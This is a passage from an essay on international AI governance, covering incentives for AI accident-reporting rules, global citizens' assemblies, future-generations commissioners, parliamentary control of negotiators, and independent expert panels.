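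Suppose a rule on reporting AI accidents costs 3 to the country where an accident starts and saves 8 for the country that gets the warning. A country that is certain to be the source will refuse. If instead it thinks it has a probability *p* of being the source and will otherwise receive the warning, it expects to gain

8(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 8 − 11*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below about 73 per cent. So the rule can win over even a country that considers itself twice as likely to cause the next accident as to suffer it.

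On some AI questions, countries already know which rules would favor them. The United States knows that it has most of the computing power, so the thought that it might have had none won't easily persuade it to share. But an American official can't be sure whether the next runaway agent will be American or whose hospitals it will damage. Delegates can also create some uncertainty by delaying a rule's start until the ranking of countries may have changed, although people remain unprotected in the meantime.

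Uncertainty can also delay agreement, because a government that can't predict a rule's effects may prefer to wait. And it protects only people whose place the decision-makers might one day take. A dictator doesn't expect to become a member of the minority he persecutes, and nobody alive today will be among the people born in 2090, so uncertainty doesn't protect either group.

### Giving absent people a voice

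In 2021 a group of campaigners and researchers organised the Global Assembly to present the views of a cross-section of humanity to climate negotiators. They picked 100 points on a world map by lottery, with crowded places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations recruited several people near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change. The members deliberated online for 68 hours, with interpreters and help with internet access, and wrote a declaration, which the organisers launched at that year's climate summit in Glasgow.

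With 100 places allotted in proportion to population, India and China would each get about 18 members and Estonia would usually get none. But 100 people are a small sample. If half of humanity held an opinion, between 40 and 60 of the members would probably hold it, so a vote of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence of what the world thinks. The members had also spent weeks learning about a subject that most people have never studied, so they did more than report opinions.

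Researchers who evaluated the assembly found that it had little effect on the negotiators. The negotiators had no duty to respond to it, and most governments had settled their positions before it reported. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had much more influence a few years earlier, because its recommendations went to a parliamentary committee and then, in 2018, to a referendum.

Brazil's Global Ethical Stocktake, which brought artists, philosophers and Indigenous people into the preparations for COP30, had some of the same weaknesses. In IDOS's *Bringing Ethics into Climate Action*, the climate sociologist Niklas Wagner points out that the Stocktake took place outside the formal talks and that its Geneva meeting, called at short notice, admitted only UN-accredited participants. An assembly on AI would have to report before governments set their delegates' instructions, and it would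 have more influence if the Global Dialogue's co-chairs had to respond to its recommendations in writing.

People who have not been born can't join an assembly, so several countries have appointed someone to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. She opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, though it also cited the cost. Israel had a commission that could comment on bills in parliament, but it lasted only one term, and Hungary reduced its ombudsman for future generations to a deputy's post after a few years. Such offices seem vulnerable when they annoy people. They also have an unusual accountability problem, because future generations can't tell a commissioner that she has misunderstood what they want.

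It is easier to find out how a policy will affect foreigners who are alive now. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state that plans a project such as a nuclear power station must assess the effects across its borders, notify the countries at risk and let their public comment. The state may still build the power station afterwards. A similar assessment of AI policies would fulfil many of governments' duties under the trustee theory, and it would give a Kenyan delegate a document to quote when an exporter claims that a rule has no bearing on safety. But the exporter would write the assessment, so someone independent would have to check it.

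### Changing the instructions through parliament

Denmark's parliament shows how closely legislators can control a negotiator. Before an important vote in the EU's Council, a Danish minister has to present her position to the parliament's European Affairs Committee, and she can't go ahead if parties with a majority of seats oppose it. If she needs to change her position during the talks, she goes back to the committee for a new mandate.

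A committee like this makes a minister more accountable to Danes and does nothing in itself for anybody else. It may even narrow the set of deals she can make. But it also gives legislators a place to ask what a position would do to foreigners, and they could turn that question into a legal duty. Such a law might require a minister to do the following before she tells delegates to oppose a safety rule:

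- estimate the deaths and serious injuries that the rule would prevent abroad;
- ask independent experts to check the estimate;
- give parliament her reasons for opposing the rule, in a closed session if they are secret.

British arms export rules provide a rough precedent. They required ministers to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the buyer would use the weapons in serious violations of the laws of war. Campaigners challenged sales to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether past attacks had broken those laws. The government stopped granting new licences for weapons that might be used in Yemen while it made the assessment. In 2020 it described the possible violations as isolated incidents and resumed granting licences.

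Courts can thus make ministers consider foreign deaths, though they may still leave the conclusion to the ministers. Even so, this requirement can help. In the earlier example, the delegate with orders to block a three-day reporting rule suspected that it would save lives but had no figures. This law would have required her ministry to produce some, and a minister who has to list "forty deaths a year" beside "lawsuits" may decide to accept the rule. The delegate could then follow her new instructions without deceiving anyone.

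This change would reduce accountability the least, because voters can still remove the people who decide. But it depends on voters and legislators caring enough to pass the law, which would be least likely to pass where a government has the most to gain from harming foreigners.

### Would an independent delegate represent anybody?

If a government sent delegates to AI talks with a vote and no instructions, they would still not represent humanity, because nobody outside their country would have chosen them. Their own voters would also have lost control of them. A panel of benevolent computer scientists with the power to bind states would have the same problem, because people who disagreed with them about, for example, how to balance cheap medicine against safe medicine could not vote them out. These delegates would do worse on the authorisation test than the ones they replaced.

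The objection has much less force against people who only advise, draft or monitor. If the AI panel makes a mistake, governments can reject its report, and if a chair writes a bad text, delegates can vote it down or refuse consensus. International nuclear inspectors take no instructions from the countries they inspect, but they don't need a mandate from all of humanity, because they report what they find and governments decide what to do about it.

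Advisers have some power because they choose which topics to cover. Tucker and colleagues note that the AI panel's first report emphasised advanced AI and catastrophe, which are the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and gave less space to the everyday harms of existing systems. They want the panel to publish how it picks topics and to show where its members disagree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its findings a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, so a delegate can't tell which findings were contested. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, an earlier expert report also chaired by Yoshua Bengio, did a little better, since it says that dissenting views could appear in the text.

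### What would powerful states accept?

The United States has already rejected the mildest of these reforms, citing its sovereignty when it voted against appointing the AI panel's members. The panel went ahead, with two American members, because it needed only a majority in the General Assembly. China voted in favour and immediately urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", the subject where Chinese policy has most to offer poorer countries. Powerful states seem to tolerate independent advice when they can't prevent it or when they expect to like it.

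States have more reason to accept neutral drafting, because they can still refuse the result. They will also accept a duty to publish effects on foreigners more readily if it covers only grave dangers and leaves the decision to them. The American president would probably resist a law imposing this duty, since American representatives at the UN vote as the president instructs. Britain might find it easier, since its arms export rules have already made ministers do something similar.

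Governments are more reluctant to accept inspections than any of these, because inspectors may learn military secrets. They let nuclear inspectors in partly because they can turn down individuals they distrust, and they would surely want the same right over AI inspectors. The United States and China might begin with something smaller. As of mid-November 2026, they had not agreed on a threshold for sending an alert through their new warning channel. Each government could ask a few engineers, serving in a personal capacity, to work with the other side's engineers on a draft threshold, which either government could still reject.
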